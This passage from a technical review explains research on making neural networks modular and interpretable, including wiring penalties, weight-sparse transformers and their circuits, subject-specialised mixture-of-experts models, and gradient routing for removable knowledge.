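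If a network trained from scratch has four equal blocks and block 1 recognises trucks, swapping all of its neurons with those of block 3, connections included, changes neither the outputs nor the share of weight inside the blocks. Both parts of the loss are therefore the same whichever of the two blocks recognises trucks, so which one does depends on the random starting weights. The penalty also doesn't require any block to specialise in trucks.

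Golechha and colleagues tested specialisation by switching off either a single cluster or all clusters but one. In the clustered image classifier, one cluster could recognise trucks by itself, and the network could not recognise them without it. Another did the same for ships and also helped with airplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have pointed fronts. However, clusters in an ordinary network trained without the penalty specialised just as much. In Gemma-1B, clusters hardly specialised with or without the penalty.

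The paper gives conflicting accounts of the smaller language models. The introduction reports that a single cluster of GPT-2 or Pythia typically could not handle an example alone, whether or not the model was trained with the penalty. An appendix reports that about 30% of examples needed all four clusters in an ordinary model, but only 1% did in a clustered one. Even if the appendix is right, needing fewer clusters per example does not show that each cluster has a distinct job.

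Visible clusters also do not always match the steps a person would choose. Liu and colleagues' network for addition modulo 59 had three parallel branches, and removing any one reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the branches to voters in a majority decision, but if each branch could do the sum alone, losing one would probably reduce accuracy less. When the researchers changed the starting weights by random amounts of around one millionth, the branches stayed in mostly the same places, but the later connections were quite different. Other random starting weights produced different numbers of branches.

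The clearest match between clusters and subtasks comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons to move around small grids. They kept the swapping but replaced Liu and colleagues' distance penalty with

$$L_{cc}=\lambda_{cc}\sum\log\big((d_{ij}-d_s)\,|w_{ij}|+1\big)$$

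where $d_s$ adjusts how much length matters relative to weight. The logarithm favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. If $d_{ij}-d_s=1$, two weights of 1 cost 1.39, while one weight of 2 costs 1.10. Under an L1 penalty they would cost the same.

The networks developed a separate module for each axis of movement. To check this, Soligo and colleagues disabled modules by setting all their parameters to −50. In the three-dimensional grid, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In a task where the program had to reach the correct one of two keys, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 95%. With a weaker penalty, the separation was less even. Disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

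By the time modules appeared, the average reward had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in two environments with moving obstacles and by 0.8% in the key task. Training took 17% longer. The final networks had fewer parameters, by about 90% or more, so they need less computation to run.

The task made it easy for these networks to divide the work by direction, though nothing in the training specified that division. Each axis had its own input coordinates and its own moves. The one input relevant to both directions, the identity of the correct key, stayed connected to both modules. When the researchers trained a network to play Pong, in which a paddle only moves up and down, it formed a single module. The sparse wiring was still useful there because it revealed that the network relied on the opponent's position, a strategy that would fail against an opponent who played differently.

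As with built-in modules, separate inputs and outputs helped, and a designer could perhaps fix their positions to control where the modules form. But some subtasks share inputs and outputs. A language model takes in and expresses knowledge of virology and ordinary biology through the same tokens, so a wiring penalty has no basis for separating them.

There is also little evidence at larger scales. Liu and colleagues ran every experiment on a laptop-class processor, usually in minutes. The largest model in any of these wiring-penalty experiments is Gemma-1B, with roughly a billion parameters, and Golechha and colleagues only fine-tuned it. A related approach limits which neurons can connect instead of penalising distance. *Topoformer* (2025) reports that a large BERT model trained with such spatial constraints developed an orderly layout in each layer without a significant loss in performance,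 but training, not the designer, determined what went where.

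## Training with most weights set to zero

Wiring penalties discourage some connections but usually leave most of them in place. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with nearly all connections removed. They reasoned that a neuron with few connections cannot spread a concept over many places, so its role should be easier to work out. In small models, they were able to trace some behaviours weight by weight. But training still determines which weights survive and what they do, so the researchers had to discover each part's job afterwards.

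### Keeping only the largest weights

Training starts with a dense network, in which nearly all weights are nonzero. After every update, the training program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps half of the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.05, for example, 0.9 and −0.7 remain. The fraction it keeps shrinks steadily over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the program still computes its gradient and keeps the weight if a later update makes it large enough.

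The limit applies to connections, so the researchers could add neurons without adding nonzero weights. They also set three quarters of the activations to zero at each point in the network. They kept a table of how likely each token is to follow another dense, so that the sparse weights didn't have to store these pairs.

Size alone determines which weights survive, so, as with the wiring penalties, nothing in the method ties a job to a particular neuron.

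### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues tested their Python models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. In one, the model must close a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string to choose between `.add` for a set and `+=` for a string.

For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could do it. A node is a single neuron, or a single number that an attention head or MLP reads, computes or writes. If node $i$ has activation $x_i$, and its average over the training text is $\bar x_i$, the pruned network uses

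$$\tilde x_i = m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar x_i$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for nodes in the circuit and 0 for the rest. A search adjusts the $m_i$, leaving the weights alone, to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node it keeps. Since $m_i$ jumps between 0 and 1, it has no useful gradient, and the search uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The target is a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct continuation a probability of about 86%.

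The researchers compared a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's, averaged over the tasks. The ablation tests described earlier showed that the sparse model's circuits were both sufficient and necessary for their tasks.

### Three circuits traced by hand

The researchers then worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The string-closing circuit described earlier has 12 nodes and 9 edges (nonzero weights between nodes), few enough to draw in full. Its two neurons are in the first MLP. One detects opening quotation marks and the other detects their type. The attention head that uses them is in layer 10. The head's query is effectively constant, so it finds the opening mark whatever the string contains.

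The two neurons and the parts of the head that use them have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

The bracket-counting circuit determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal that marks opening brackets over all $n$ tokens so far:

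$$\text{depth signal}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} b_t$$

Here $b_t$ is large at an opening bracket and near zero elsewhere. A later head makes the model predict two closing brackets if the signal exceeds a threshold.

An average is an unreliable count because it also depends on the number of tokens. If $b_t$ is 1 at each opening bracket, two brackets among 20 tokens give 0.1, but two among 80 give 0.025, less than a single bracket among 20. The researchers predicted that the model would close a long nested list with too few brackets, and that unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment would make it close a flat list with too many. Both predictions were correct. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. The correct predictions are strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers had not used these mistakes to find the circuit.

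This circuit was harder to isolate than the string-closing one. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate.

They only partly understood the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type. When a program contains `current = set()`, one head copies the variable's name to the position of `set()`. When `current` appears again, a second head uses the name to find that position and retrieve the type.

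### Whether a circuit shows what the model really does

Freezing the other nodes at their averages is a fairly lenient test. Causal scrubbing is stricter. It replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on a random input, and it swaps activations that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass this test.

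*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced their main results but also found evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's true computations. As with Lepori and colleagues' masks, the search for a circuit could construct a way of getting the right answer that the full network does not use.

Removing a circuit does not always damage performance. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse model the size of GPT-2 small as a comparison for their own method. On two of four tasks, removing the sparse model's circuits barely affected performance or improved it. This does not contradict the results for much sparser models, because only about 68% of this model's weights were zero and its activations were not sparse.

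Comparisons between circuits also depend on seemingly minor choices. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers to choose the next step in short logic proofs, then listed the ten attention heads most involved in each model's circuits. The lists for a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero had an overlap of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score two lists of ten would get if they shared eight heads.

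But many heads had tied scores, and the program had broken ties by choosing the lowest-numbered head. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random for the same models, the overlap fell to 0.03, or about one shared head in every two comparisons. Groups of connections overlapped by 0.16, barely more than the 0.155 expected by chance. A claim that two models use the same circuit therefore means little unless it is given with the selection rule and a random baseline.

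They had stronger evidence for other findings. Some components appeared in the circuit for a proof that combined two rules but not in the circuits for either rule alone. Removing them from the sparse model cut accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed above 99%. These components seem to help combine the rules, although nobody assigned them that role.

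### Reading one weight at a time

Circuits explain only the tasks that researchers think to test. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead examined individual MLP weights over the whole range of training text. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short programs describing those places. For example, one weight in a model trained on stories mattered mainly near words such as "called" and "shouted".

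To test a description $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ applied, and then only where $f$ applied. The score is

$$\min(\text{recovery},\ 1-\text{inverse})$$

where recovery is the share of the lost performance that returns when the weight works only where $f$ applies, and inverse is the share that returns when it works only elsewhere. Suppose removing the weight entirely raises the loss by 0.010. If the increase is only 0.001 with the weight restored where $f$ applies, recovery is 0.9. If it is 0.008 with the weight restored everywhere else, inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A description also fails if it covers more than half of all positions.

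The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. In the final column, passing requires a description to hold reliably across ten samples of new text.

| Model | Weights at zero | Passed on the original text | Held on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' Python model | about 99% | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | about 98% | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | none | 13.2% | 1.5% |
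| Pythia-70m | none | 12.0% | 0.4% |

In the sparse models, 20–30% of the weights with a large effect on the loss were interpretable, compared with 0–3% in the dense ones. Testing the descriptions on new text was important, since almost all of those for dense models failed. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no reliable short description. A successful description also specifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

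### The cost, and the limits on size

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units for block multiplication can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the other units about 60 trillion. Training also has to compute gradients for the zero weights, in case some should become nonzero again, and it leaves many neurons permanently inactive. Better software could reduce the gap, but the researchers do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

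In a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same reduces both. More training data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so a model may become harder to interpret as it learns more.

In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described it as a challenge to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. No larger general-purpose model of this kind appears to have been released since. Sheng and Fu's models had 416 million parameters, about 100 million of them nonzero at 75% sparsity, but they learned only nine kinds of artificial proof task.

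The behaviours that matter most for safety may also need much larger circuits. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out, in a comment on Gao and colleagues' announcement, that a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

### Using sparse models to study dense ones

Since sparse models are unlikely to replace dense ones, Gao and colleagues also tried using them as readable stand-ins for existing dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a "bridge" before each attention and MLP step. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back. The training rewards accurate conversion and requires the combined network to match the dense model's predictions when the computation starts in one model and crosses a bridge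 into the other.

The researchers tested this on a four-layer dense model. They gave it a string opening with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's node for quote type to indicate a single mark, and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, where they changed a node that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. Two edits in one small model are only preliminary evidence. They show that the sparse model can help steer the dense one, but not that the two compute their answers in the same way.

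Yan and colleagues convert a trained dense model into a sparse one instead of training a sparse model from scratch. They approximate each weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones, so that every unit between the two has few connections. In GPT-2 small, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices and then fine-tuned the nonzero weights. The loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for their sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The conversion used less than 1% as much text as training from scratch, not counting the text used to train GPT-2. In a 27-billion-parameter model, they replaced only one matrix.

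Some dense circuits may be small enough to study without any conversion. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether an ordinary model made verbs agree with their subjects. A circuit of 100 neurons is still much harder to follow than the two neurons that detect quotation marks in the sparse model.

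### Sparse activations instead of sparse weights

A less compute-intensive option is to keep the weights dense but let only a few units be active at a time. Mixture-of-experts models do this with whole blocks of parameters, but it also works with single neurons. In an early version, strong activations suppressed weak ones. Barez and colleagues explain that the weak activations still carried mixtures of features, which a later rescaling step could amplify. Newer designs avoid this by setting weak activations to exactly zero.

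Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina did this in a five-layer model of children's stories (*Sparse Transformer*, October 2026). Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute for any token. They measured readability by having a language model describe what activated each neuron, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new examples. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% by chance. A dense model with equally wide layers scored 67%, so most of the improvement came from sparsity rather than width.

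The circuits were small too. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat". That word kept 95% of its original probability when only 11 neurons were left on, and 20% when those 11 were switched off instead. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reach 95%. However, each of these circuits explains a single prediction, whereas Gao and colleagues' circuits cover a whole task.

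Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) scaled sparse activations to a model with 1.3 billion parameters in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. Before each MLP, their model replaces the residual stream with a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large fixed set. Storing all the directions would take too much memory, so the model computes each one from its index number. For each position in the direction, it checks a fixed selection of the index's binary digits and makes the entry positive if an even number of them are 1, and negative otherwise. This parity rule makes all the directions nearly perpendicular to one another.

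The 1.3-billion-parameter model needed 6.7 times as much text as a dense model to reach a similar loss, and each token took about 1.2 times as long, so training took roughly eight times as long overall. A 203-million-parameter version took about 14 times as long. These are large increases, but far below the 100 to 1,000 times for sparse weights.

Mack and colleagues compared their features with those from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained afterwards to break a dense model's activations into features. On three tasks, they could change the model's answer by editing fewer features than with the autoencoders. But short descriptions fitted their features less well, scoring 0.80 against 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of autoencoder. The MLPs can use only information that passes through the bottleneck, but the attention heads have no such restriction. The designers fix every direction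 before training, but training determines what each one represents.

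## Experts tied to subject areas

Many of the largest language models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of the available blocks of parameters, called experts. Ordinary training seldom divides subjects among the experts, but designers can get subject experts by labelling the training data or by making all the tokens in a document share a limited set of experts.

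### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A typical layer of this kind replaces the single MLP with many MLPs, the experts. A small network called the router reads each token's residual stream $x_t$ and gives every expert $i$ a probability $p_{t,i}$. Only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities run. If $K_t$ is that set, the layer outputs

$$\sum_{i\in K_t} p_{t,i}\,E_i(x_t)+\sum_j E^{(s)}_j(x_t)$$

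where the $E^{(s)}_j$ are shared experts, which some models run on every token. A model with 128 experts and $k=8$ can store far more than a dense model that costs the same to run.

Left alone, a router may send nearly everything to a few favourites, much like the collapse in small modular networks. Training therefore usually adds a load-balancing loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{LB}=n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

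Here $n$ is the number of experts the router can choose from, $f_i$ is the share of tokens it sends to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability it gives that expert. If the router uses four experts equally, the loss is $4\times4\times\frac14\times\frac14=1$. If it sends every token to one of them with probability 1, the loss is 4.

### What ordinary experts learn

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a standard model as a baseline for their own design. It had 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active for each token. They grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by the experts the router favoured and had an AI coding tool describe each group. The descriptions were mostly of word types, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles.

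Load balancing may encourage experts to specialize in word types rather than subjects. Training programs often compute the balancing loss over a small batch of only a few documents. This penalizes an expert in medicine, which would be idle in most batches, more than an expert in prepositions, which would be used in all of them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues appear to have balanced their standard model over much larger batches, and it still sorted tokens by word type.

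Since every document contains prepositions and names, every document needs most of the experts. Keeping only the 25% of experts most relevant to a subject lowered the standard model's score on exam questions in that subject by about 10 points, and keeping only 12.5% lowered it by about 15.

A much larger model showed only slightly more separation. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) studied Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters. They picked out the 16 experts per layer most associated with each of six areas: Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general knowledge, and blocked the router from using each group in turn. A group counted as a module only if blocking it harmed its own area more than blocking random groups of the same size did, and harmed no other area more than a third as much as its own.

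Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Removing it raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80, compared with 0.43 for English, the next worst affected language. Removing the mathematics experts cut the score on mathematics problems by 16 points, but also cut the score on a general exam by 11, though these tests had only 25 and 80 questions respectively. Whether the Spanish group passed depended on the text used and the allowance for sampling error. Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic is easy to separate because it has its own script and vocabulary, while mathematics and code share mechanisms with other kinds of reasoning.

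### One expert for each source

The simplest way to assign subjects to experts is to fix the routing in advance instead of having a router learn it. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained models on text from eight sources, including court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments and product reviews. Every layer had one expert per source, and every token in a document went to the expert for that document's source. The researchers decided how much text each expert received, so they didn't need a load-balancing loss.

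They measured performance with perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In the smallest models, with 125 million active parameters, the experts lowered average perplexity from 20.6 to 18.4 after the same training time. With 1.3 billion active parameters, the average was 13.8 both with and without experts, even though the experts brought the total to 7 billion parameters.

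That average includes both gains and losses. Perplexity fell from 14.0 to 12.6 on product reviews but rose from 28.4 to 30.6 on Reddit and from 13.8 to 14.6 on general web pages. Gururangan and colleagues think that sources that overlap with others do worse when they can no longer share parameters, and they conclude that fixed labels are "too rigid".

Their remedy was to combine the experts when using the model. Each expert $j$ gets a weight equal to the probability that the text so far, $x_{<t}$, came from its source:

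$$g_j=\frac{p(x_{<t}\mid j)\,p(j)}{\sum_{m} p(x_{<t}\mid m)\,p(m)}$$

The term $p(x_{<t}\mid j)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the preceding text when it uses only expert $j$, and $p(j)$ is estimated in advance from a sample of similar text. For Reddit comments, the estimated mix was about 80% Reddit, 11% web pages and 8% news. Mixing the experts lowered the largest model's average perplexity to 13.4. A dense model with an extra token naming the source also reached 13.4, so at that size the experts' main advantage was that developers could add or remove them.

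To test removal, the researchers switched off one expert at a time in the smallest model. They compared each result with a model trained from scratch on data that had books in place of that expert's source.

| Test text | All experts | Its expert removed | Never trained on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| General web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
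| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Removing the medical expert produced only about two thirds of the difference between the full model and one that had never seen medical papers. The attention heads and token embeddings, which learn from all eight sources, remain after an expert is removed. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removal does not guarantee forgetting.

Copying the expert closest to a new source and training only the copy adds a subject without making the model forget anything it already knew. Adding eight experts this way, each trained for an hour or less, lowered the largest model's perplexity on eight new sources from 17.0 to 12.5.

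### Experts trained apart

Developers can also train the experts separately and join them afterwards. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) copy a trained model several times and train each copy on its own subject, such as code or mathematics. They then combine the copies into a single model, using the copies' MLPs as its experts and averaging the remaining parameters, including attention. They train this model further so that a router learns to choose experts for each token.

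The main advantage is efficiency, since the copies can train in parallel with little communication. But the subject assignments apply only during this separate training. Once the router is in use, it can send mathematics to an expert other than the one trained on it.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) omits joint training. Each data owner trains an expert on their own data without sharing it, and the router directs text using information about each expert's subject. If an owner later withdraws, the model runs without that expert and needs no retraining. Because there is no joint training, one owner's data cannot spread into the others' experts, so withdrawal removes that data's influence more convincingly than removing an expert from a DEMix model does.

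In tests with seven specialised datasets standing in for private ones, adding the experts to a model trained on public data improved performance by 41% on average. The combined model also outperformed a standard mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data with the same amount of computation. Data can still be withdrawn only one dataset at a time, so whatever the designer wants to remove must already match an owner's dataset.

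### Starting experts off with labelled examples

A text's source is only a rough guide to the subtask involved, since a single medical paper contains facts, arithmetic and argument. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, labelled text phrase by phrase rather than by source. They wanted four experts for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, modelled on networks in the human brain. They took existing models with up to 3 billion parameters and made four copies of every layer, including attention. A router sends each token to one of the copies.

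Training has three stages:

1. The experts train on 3,055 worked answers to questions about logic, social situations and the world. GPT-4o labelled each phrase with one of the four experts, and the phrase's tokens go to that expert.
2. The experts stay fixed while the router learns from the same answers which expert to use.
3. The whole model trains on 939,000 ordinary examples without labels, and the router makes all the choices.

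The router kept using the experts in much the same way throughout the third stage, even though that stage could have undone the first two. Ablations after training give stronger evidence that the experts perform their assigned functions. Removing the logic expert greatly lowered scores on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. Removing the language expert harmed performance on every benchmark, which makes sense if all the other experts depend on it.

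In other cases, the experts matched their planned roles less closely. Some groups of tasks in broader benchmarks relied on several experts. AlKhamissi and colleagues also used a test adapted from brain research to look for the neurons that responded most to language. In the early layers these were mostly in the language expert, but in later layers more of them were in the world expert. Copying only the MLPs, as most mixture-of-experts models do, made the specialisation less clear at some model sizes.

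The models generally matched or outperformed comparable ones trained on the same data without assigned experts. So a few thousand labelled examples can influence what each expert does throughout much longer training, at least in models with up to 3 billion parameters.

### Letting each document choose its experts

Labels are hard to obtain for a trillion tokens of text. *ModuleFormer* (2023) was trained without them, using experts in both the attention and MLP parts of each layer and losses that encouraged specialisation. When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce it, it did no better than a standard model, and it got much worse when they kept fewer than 40% of the experts.

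Their own design, EMO, relies on the fact that most documents stay on one subject. For a document of $T$ tokens, the router first computes its usual probabilities $p_t$ for every token. It averages them and chooses the $d$ experts with the highest averages as the document's pool:

$$\mathcal{D}=\text{Top-}d\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\right)$$

It then sets the probabilities of all experts outside the pool to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Each token uses its top $k$ experts from within the pool.

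Suppose a document has two tokens and there are four experts, with a pool of $d=2$ experts for the document and $k=1$ expert for each token. The router's probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05) for the first token and (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) for the second. The averages are (0.35, 0.3, 0.125, 0.225), so the pool contains experts 1 and 2, which have the highest averages. The second token would have gone to expert 4, but it has to use expert 2 instead. Over many documents, this constraint brings experts that are useful for the same subject into the same pools.

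Load balancing that covers only a few documents at a time pushes each document's tokens towards many experts instead of a small pool, and Wang and colleagues found that this made training unstable. They therefore added up the router's choices across all the processors training the model. This total covers enough documents that each can keep to a small pool while the pools together use all the experts about equally.

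They also chose the pool size $d$ at random for each document, from 8 to all 127 of the experts the router controls. In shorter trial runs, a model trained only with pools of 32 scored 36.6 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, when it used 32 experts, but 33.6 when it used all of them. A model trained with random pool sizes scored 37.0 with 32 experts and 38.1 with all of them.

The final model was the same size as the standard one and was trained on the same trillion tokens. To make a smaller model for one subject, the researchers ran a few example questions through it, ranked each layer's experts by their average probability, and kept only the top-ranked ones. Scores fell by about 1 point when they kept 25% of the experts and by about 3 when they kept 12.5%. On MMLU, the model scored 42.8 with all the experts, 41.4 with 25% and 39.9 with 12.5%. Guessing scores 25 on this test,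 so a 3-point loss is about a sixth of the full model's margin over guessing.

These averages leave out a miscellaneous category called "other". In the shorter runs, the reduced models did worse on this category than small models trained from scratch, as one might expect if each pool holds only part of what a general test requires.

Wang and colleagues write that the full model matches the standard one, but it scored lower on four of the five sets of tests:

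| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The differences are small, but the shorter runs, on 130 billion tokens, had the same pattern, with EMO ahead on MMLU and behind on the other four. The pools therefore probably reduce performance slightly.

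Adding the pools late is less effective. A standard model that used them only for the last 50 billion tokens of training scored 38.8 on MMLU with 25% of its experts, 2.6 points less than the model that had used pools from the start.

### Labels or document boundaries

EMO's groups of tokens were about subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews, and related subjects used similar experts. Nobody chose these subjects in advance, so a designer who wants a separate group for virology has to look for it after training, and may find that virology shares experts with the rest of medicine. DEMix and FlexOlmo let the designer choose the groups before training, provided that someone can sort the text. However, the sorting may not suit the model, as with Reddit and general web pages.

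Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off experts to withhold risky biomedical knowledge, but they do not test this. Their experiments show that a few experts are enough for a subject, not that the model fails at the subject without them. The discarded experts may also encode knowledge of the subject. EMO's attention heads and shared expert are trained on every document, as are DEMix's shared parts. Reliable removal therefore also requires control over what the shared parameters learn, which is what gradient masks are for.

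## Masking gradients so that chosen data train chosen parameters

In DEMix, each document passes through only its own expert, so the experts separate computation as well as learning. Cloud and colleagues' gradient routing separates only the learning. Every prediction still uses the whole network, but the designer restricts which parts each example updates.

### Blocking part of the backward pass

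For each step $v$ in a network's computation, backpropagation finds the rate at which the loss $L$ changes with the output of $v$. It adds up the contributions from every later step $u$ that uses $v$ directly. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a weight $\alpha$ that the designer sets:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u\in\mathrm{child}(v)}\alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

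The tildes mark derivatives that include these weights, which can differ between training examples $z_i$. With every weight at 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. A weight of 0 blocks the gradient along that link, and a negative weight reverses it.

Suppose a network's output is $a+b$, where one part of the network produces $a=1$ and another produces $b=2$, and the correct output is 5. Ordinary training would raise both $a$ and $b$. If the designer blocks the gradient to $b$, only the part that produces $a$ learns from this example. But $b$ still counts towards the prediction, so the error is 2, rather than the 4 it would be without $b$.

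Masking the gradients takes one line of code per layer. Machine-learning software has a function, usually called "detach" or "stop-gradient", that returns a value unchanged but blocks gradients from flowing back through it. The program replaces a layer's output with mask × output + (1 − mask) × detach(output). The two terms add up to the original output, so the prediction stays the same, but the gradient flows only through the first term. The extra computation is negligible.

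### Splitting a code for digits

Cloud and colleagues tried this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Their autoencoder encoded each handwritten digit as 32 numbers. They let gradients from digits 0–4 pass back through only one half of the code, and gradients from digits 5–9 through only the other half. They also penalised large values in the code and correlations between its halves.

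To check the split, they trained a separate decoder to rebuild all ten digits from the half meant for 5–9. The table shows its average error per pixel.

| How the code was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalties without routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing without penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| No routing, digits 5–9 only, size penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |
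| No routing, digits 5–9 only, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Routing and penalties gave a clean split together but not separately. The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where a code learned entirely from 5–9 worked just as well for 0–4, presumably because the digits share strokes. Leaving out data therefore doesn't always prevent a network from learning the ability. Adding the size penalty to that set-up came close to the result with routing, so the penalty accounts for much of the separation.

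Cloud and colleagues call this kind of separation "unnatural" for the network. When they split an image classifier's internal representation between two groups of 50 classes, the split worked but accuracy fell considerably. The routing, rather than the penalty, seemed to cause the drop.

### A fixed place for California

Routing can also give a concept a fixed place in a language model. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter transformer on web text. Whenever the token to predict was "California", they blocked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 for every dimension of the residual stream except the first.

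After training, they ranked the vocabulary by how closely each token's output weights lined up with that first number. "California" ranked first, followed by variants of the word and then Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida. "Sacramento" was in the top ten, and the top 300 included "almonds" and "Schwarzenegger". The researchers had routed none of these. The list also included some apparent noise, such as "timeout" and "villain".

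The number affects what the model writes. When 30 was subtracted from it partway through the network, four of five samples were about California or mentioned it, and the fifth was about the nervous system. None of the five unaltered samples mentioned the state.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues then used routing to make knowledge removable. They call their procedure Expand, Route, Ablate. The designer adds neurons to a model, trains the model from scratch while routing unwanted material to the new neurons, and then deletes those neurons. The forget data are the examples whose effects should end up in the removable neurons, and the retain data are all other examples.

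They first tested this on a 28-million-parameter model and 400,000 children's stories. The forget data were the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers, and slowed or reversed learning in those layers' original neurons on tokens typical of the forget stories. For "tree", the original neurons learned at −0.75 times the usual rate, which made them worse at predicting the word while the new neurons got better. For "bird", which is common in all the stories but more common in the forget stories, the rate was about 0.27 times the usual rate. After deleting the new neurons, they repaired some of the damage by briefly training the model on 64 retain stories.

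When every forget story was labelled, the hardest method to undo was data filtering, which means training from scratch without the forget data. Expand, Route, Ablate did better than filtering when some forget stories were unlabelled and went in with the retain data. According to figures in the forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, it raised the loss on forget stories by about 0.5 when half of them were labelled, compared with about 0.3 for filtering. With a quarter labelled, the increases were about 0.25 and 0.15. A DEMix-style model with a forget expert failed unless every forget story had a label. Deleting the forget expert lowered the loss on forget stories, because the retain expert had learned from the unlabelled ones and from far more text than the forget expert had.

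The model also got worse at ordinary stories, and more so when the researchers routed more data. One sample contains the ungrammatical sentence "They looked man looked away from a big, searching for a toy," which seems to be missing the word "tree" after "big."

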